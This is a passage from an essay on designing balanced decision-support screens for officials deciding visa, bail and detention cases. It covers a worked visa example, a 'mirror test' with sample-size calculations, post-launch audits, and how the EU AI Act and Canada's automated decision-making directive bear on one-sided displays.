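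Predictions and recommendations belong in separate places on the screen. The official should see the cut-off, and who set it, next to the recommendation. An official can then question the cut-off without doubting the prediction. Kentucky's bail reform is good evidence that a recommendation can change decisions while the scoring stays the same. It is still unclear whether separating the two on screen makes officials more independent.

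If the law allows an outcome, the screen should offer it and the tool should be able to recommend it. Releases from immigration detention in the United States roughly halved after ICE removed the release recommendation, but the same update made other changes, so the evidence is only suggestive. Designers of patient decision aids disagree about whether to always include doing nothing as an option. Abhyankar and colleagues suggest describing what would happen if the patient did nothing, even when it isn't a reasonable choice. An agency could likewise describe what would happen under lawful outcomes that are rarely suitable.

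Accepting the tool's recommendation should take as much work as rejecting it, including any work after the click. An agency can ask officials for a one-sentence explanation in both cases or in neither. Asking in both takes longer but encourages officials to think before they accept a recommendation. Experiments on defaults suggest that small differences in design can change choices, though publication bias makes the size of the effect uncertain. Nobody has measured how the unequal buttons in IPIC affect officials' choices.

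Each statement in a summary should link to its source. Microsoft's *Contrastive explanations*, a page of design advice, reproduces two machine-written arguments about the claim that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune. The argument against the claim is that more than one spacecraft must have visited because there are discussions of future missions. A reader who opened the source could catch this mistake. Most participants in the fact-checking experiment opened documents that were one click away. However, links don't show what a summary left out.

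When the law gives officials aims besides reducing risk, the screen should also show facts relevant to those aims. Green and Chen's loan experiment is reasonable evidence that a score can make people more cautious, but it did not test whether showing more about an applicant's need would reverse this effect. The main reason for this principle is therefore officials' duty to consider every relevant factor.

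### The visa screen, rebuilt

Suppose the law in the invented country requires officials to judge whether a visitor will leave on time and to consider how a refusal would affect relatives who live there. The applicant has an aunt in the country who is too ill to travel. To keep the arithmetic unchanged, assume that having an aunt there does not affect the chance that the applicant will leave on time.

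The screen opens with two sentences: "Of 100 comparable applicants, 80 leave on time and 20 overstay. After counting the six facts below that have a number, the estimate is still 80 and 20." The second sentence is meant to keep readers from counting those facts twice.

| Heading | What the file shows | Odds of leaving on time | Link to source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Permanent job, with leave approved | × 3 | Employer's letter |
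| Money | Little in the bank | ÷ 2 | Bank statement |
| Family at home | Spouse and children remain at home | × 2 | Application form |
| Relatives' visa history | Brother overstayed in the same country | ÷ 3 | Visa database |
| The applicant's travel | Came home on time from two trips | × 2 | Passport stamps |
| Earlier applications | One refusal | ÷ 2 | Refusal letter |
| Property | Not checked | Unknown | None |
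| Relatives living here | Aunt is too ill to travel | No number: for the official to weigh | Hospital letter |

The headings come in the same order for every applicant, so the software can't move the brother's overstay to the top because it is alarming. A separate box below the table shows the recommendation, "Grant. Office guideline: grant at 75% or above", with the name of the manager who set the guideline. The official can grant the visa, grant a shorter stay, ask for documents or refuse. No button is preselected, and each one opens the same text box for a sentence of reasons.

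The numbers in the third column would be the hardest to get right, because the agency knows the outcomes only for visitors it admitted. A model would also have to estimate the effects of overlapping facts together. Where an agency has no good data, "unknown" is better than a guess. Some officials may also find "÷ 3" hard to interpret, and the verbal grades that Le, Miller and colleagues suggest might work better for them.

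### Where the principles conflict

A complete screen can be too long to read. This one has eight rows, but a thick file might produce forty. Raising the threshold for both sides is fairer than shortening one side. If the screen showed only facts that multiply or divide the odds by at least three, the job and the brother would remain, and the estimate would still be 80% because the four omitted facts happen to cancel each other out. In a file where they didn't, the official would see this from the line giving their combined effect.

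Some laws favour one outcome from the start. Under the rules in *Hesham Ali*, a person with a sentence of four years or more needed very compelling reasons to avoid deportation. Six of the seven judges held that tribunals should give considerable weight to this policy, which Parliament had approved. Lord Kerr dissented because he thought such factors "cannot be given a pre-ordained weight". Under the majority's presumption, a person has to make a stronger case, but family ties remain relevant. Software can state the presumption once, with its legal source, and still apply one inclusion rule to the facts. The presumption makes it more important to search for facts in the person's favour, because those facts could overcome it.

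Whoever chooses the factors also gains power over the decision. Parliament approved the rules in *Hesham Ali*, but a vendor might choose the headings in a visa tool only because the database has fields for them. Publishing the headings and the inclusion rule would let applicants and their lawyers object. IRCC keeps Chinook's keywords secret to prevent fraud, but an agency would reveal very little by saying its tool checks employment and family ties, because applicants already expect officials to ask about them. Officials also need to be able to add a fact to either side, since no list made in advance will fit every case.

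Some designers might want to counter a bias that officials already have. In medicine, Abhyankar and colleagues describe a debate about whether decision aids may do this. One suggestion is to correct misconceptions in a separate section and keep the main information balanced. Another is to call a tool that promotes one choice a "health promotion tool", so that nobody mistakes its purpose. By the same reasoning, an agency that wants fewer people in detention should say so openly, as the designers of New York's release assessment did, and adopt that goal as a policy.

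### The mirror test

A mirror test compares officials' decisions on the same cases when they are shown on two versions of a screen that are opposite in one respect. For example, one version might list the adverse facts first and the other the favourable facts, or one might give the number of people who overstay and the other the number who leave on time. If officials refuse 20% of applicants with one version and 14% with the other, the presentation is affecting decisions.

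*Providing Balanced Information about Options in Patient Decision Aids* (Martin, Andersen and colleagues, 2021) similarly recommends using experiments to test new components for cognitive bias, as well as asking patients and experts what they think.

An agency can start with a version of the test that needs no officials. It takes a file, replaces one adverse fact with a favourable fact of equal weight, and checks whether the software gives the new fact the same prominence. The logical opposite of the adverse fact may not be a suitable replacement, because the two often differ in weight. In the earlier example, a past visa refusal halves the odds, but having no refusal raises them by only an eighth, so a tool can fairly display the first and leave out the second.

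For the full test, the agency randomly assigns either officials or cases to the two versions. If each official sees only one version, nobody can notice the difference, but some officials are stricter than others, which adds noise. If each official sees both versions on different cases, strictness largely cancels out, though an alert official may guess the test's purpose. Tests of one-sided screens should use closed or invented cases, because it would be wrong to decide a real application on a screen that deliberately hides half the evidence. An agency could use live cases to compare two versions it would be willing to adopt, such as the same table in two orders.

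The number of cases depends on the size of the effect the agency wants to detect. Let p₁ and p₂ be the decision rates under the two versions. Each group then needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

cases. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. Suppose the agency wants to detect a fall in releases from 10% to 5%, the size of the drop after ICE's update. The sum is 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.0475) / 0.0025, or about 430 cases in each group.

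This calculation assumes that decisions are independent. If each official sees one version and decides m cases, the agency has to multiply the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is the share of the variation in decisions that comes from differences between officials. If each official decides 20 cases and ρ is 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95, and each group needs about 840 decisions, or 42 officials.

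An agency should be careful about calling a display neutral just because a test found no difference. Suppose the release rate is exactly 10% in both groups of 430 cases. The margin of error on the difference is still about four percentage points either way, so the display might be changing the rate by three points. In an office that decides 100,000 cases a year, that would be 3,000 people. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 6,900 independent cases per group.

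Two mirrored screens can also be equally misleading. If both leave out the applicant's job, officials may refuse the same number of people with either. A third group should therefore decide from the whole file, with enough time to read it. The agency has to run the test on the officials who will use the tool, because measures against over-reliance can backfire, as Microsoft warns.

### Checks after launch

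A display that passes testing can still become unbalanced when the agency adds a data source or changes a template. One simple check is to have experienced staff review a random sample of decided files every month for important facts that the screen left out. If 5% of screens have such a gap, a sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one. The sample should contain both grants and refusals.

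Appeals provide another check, but a biased one, because people who get what they want have no reason to appeal, and many people who are refused never do. When an appeal succeeds, the agency should check whether the decisive fact appeared on the official's screen. This requires the software to save a copy of the screen as the official saw it. A saved copy would also give courts the evidence about flags and layout that case notes leave out.

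Override rates are useful if the agency counts them separately for each recommendation. A sudden change in one direction might follow a change to the screen. The agency should not treat a low rate as success, since it could mean either that the tool is accurate or that officials have stopped checking it.

### What the EU and Canada require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, a rule on human oversight that does not yet apply, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include those that help authorities examine visa and asylum applications or decide who is eligible for public benefits. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, and disregard or override it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

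These duties were due to take effect in August 2026. Pinsent Masons' *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal* lists human oversight among the high-risk duties. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending regulation came into force on 27 July and postponed them. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. The delay was partly to give companies time to get the technical standards they need. *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, describes the changes as mainly about deadlines and says the Act keeps its risk-based approach.

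Article 14 is relevant to one-sided displays but does not address them directly. A provider could warn officials about automation bias, let them override the tool, and still list only adverse factors. Judging by the experiments of Brenner and colleagues, the warning would help officials less than showing them the missing facts.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making already applies to federal departments. It covers systems developed or procured after 1 April 2020, and older ones that a department has significantly modified. It also covers systems built from fixed rules, whereas the EU's AI Act applies only to software that meets its definition of AI. The Government of Canada counts software that produces scores, summaries or recommendations, as well as software that only presents an officer with information from several sources, so a display tool could fall under the directive.

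The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a department to complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before it puts a system into use, and to update the assessment when the system's functions or scope change. An update like ICE's, which removed a recommendation, would presumably require an updated assessment in Canada. The 2021 version of the directive also told departments to test a system's data and information for bias and other factors that could unfairly affect outcomes, to monitor those outcomes, and to allow for human intervention. The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025, after its fourth review, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

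The testing duty is the closest the directive comes to a rule on framing. A department could reasonably treat a screen that shows only adverse facts as one of the "other factors" and run a mirror test on it. But the duty focuses on the data and information the system uses. A tool can use all six facts in the visa file and pass every test for biased data, yet show the officer only three of those facts. The government's guide to the directive's scope, updated on the day of the amendment, includes summaries and displays but sets no standard for showing both sides.
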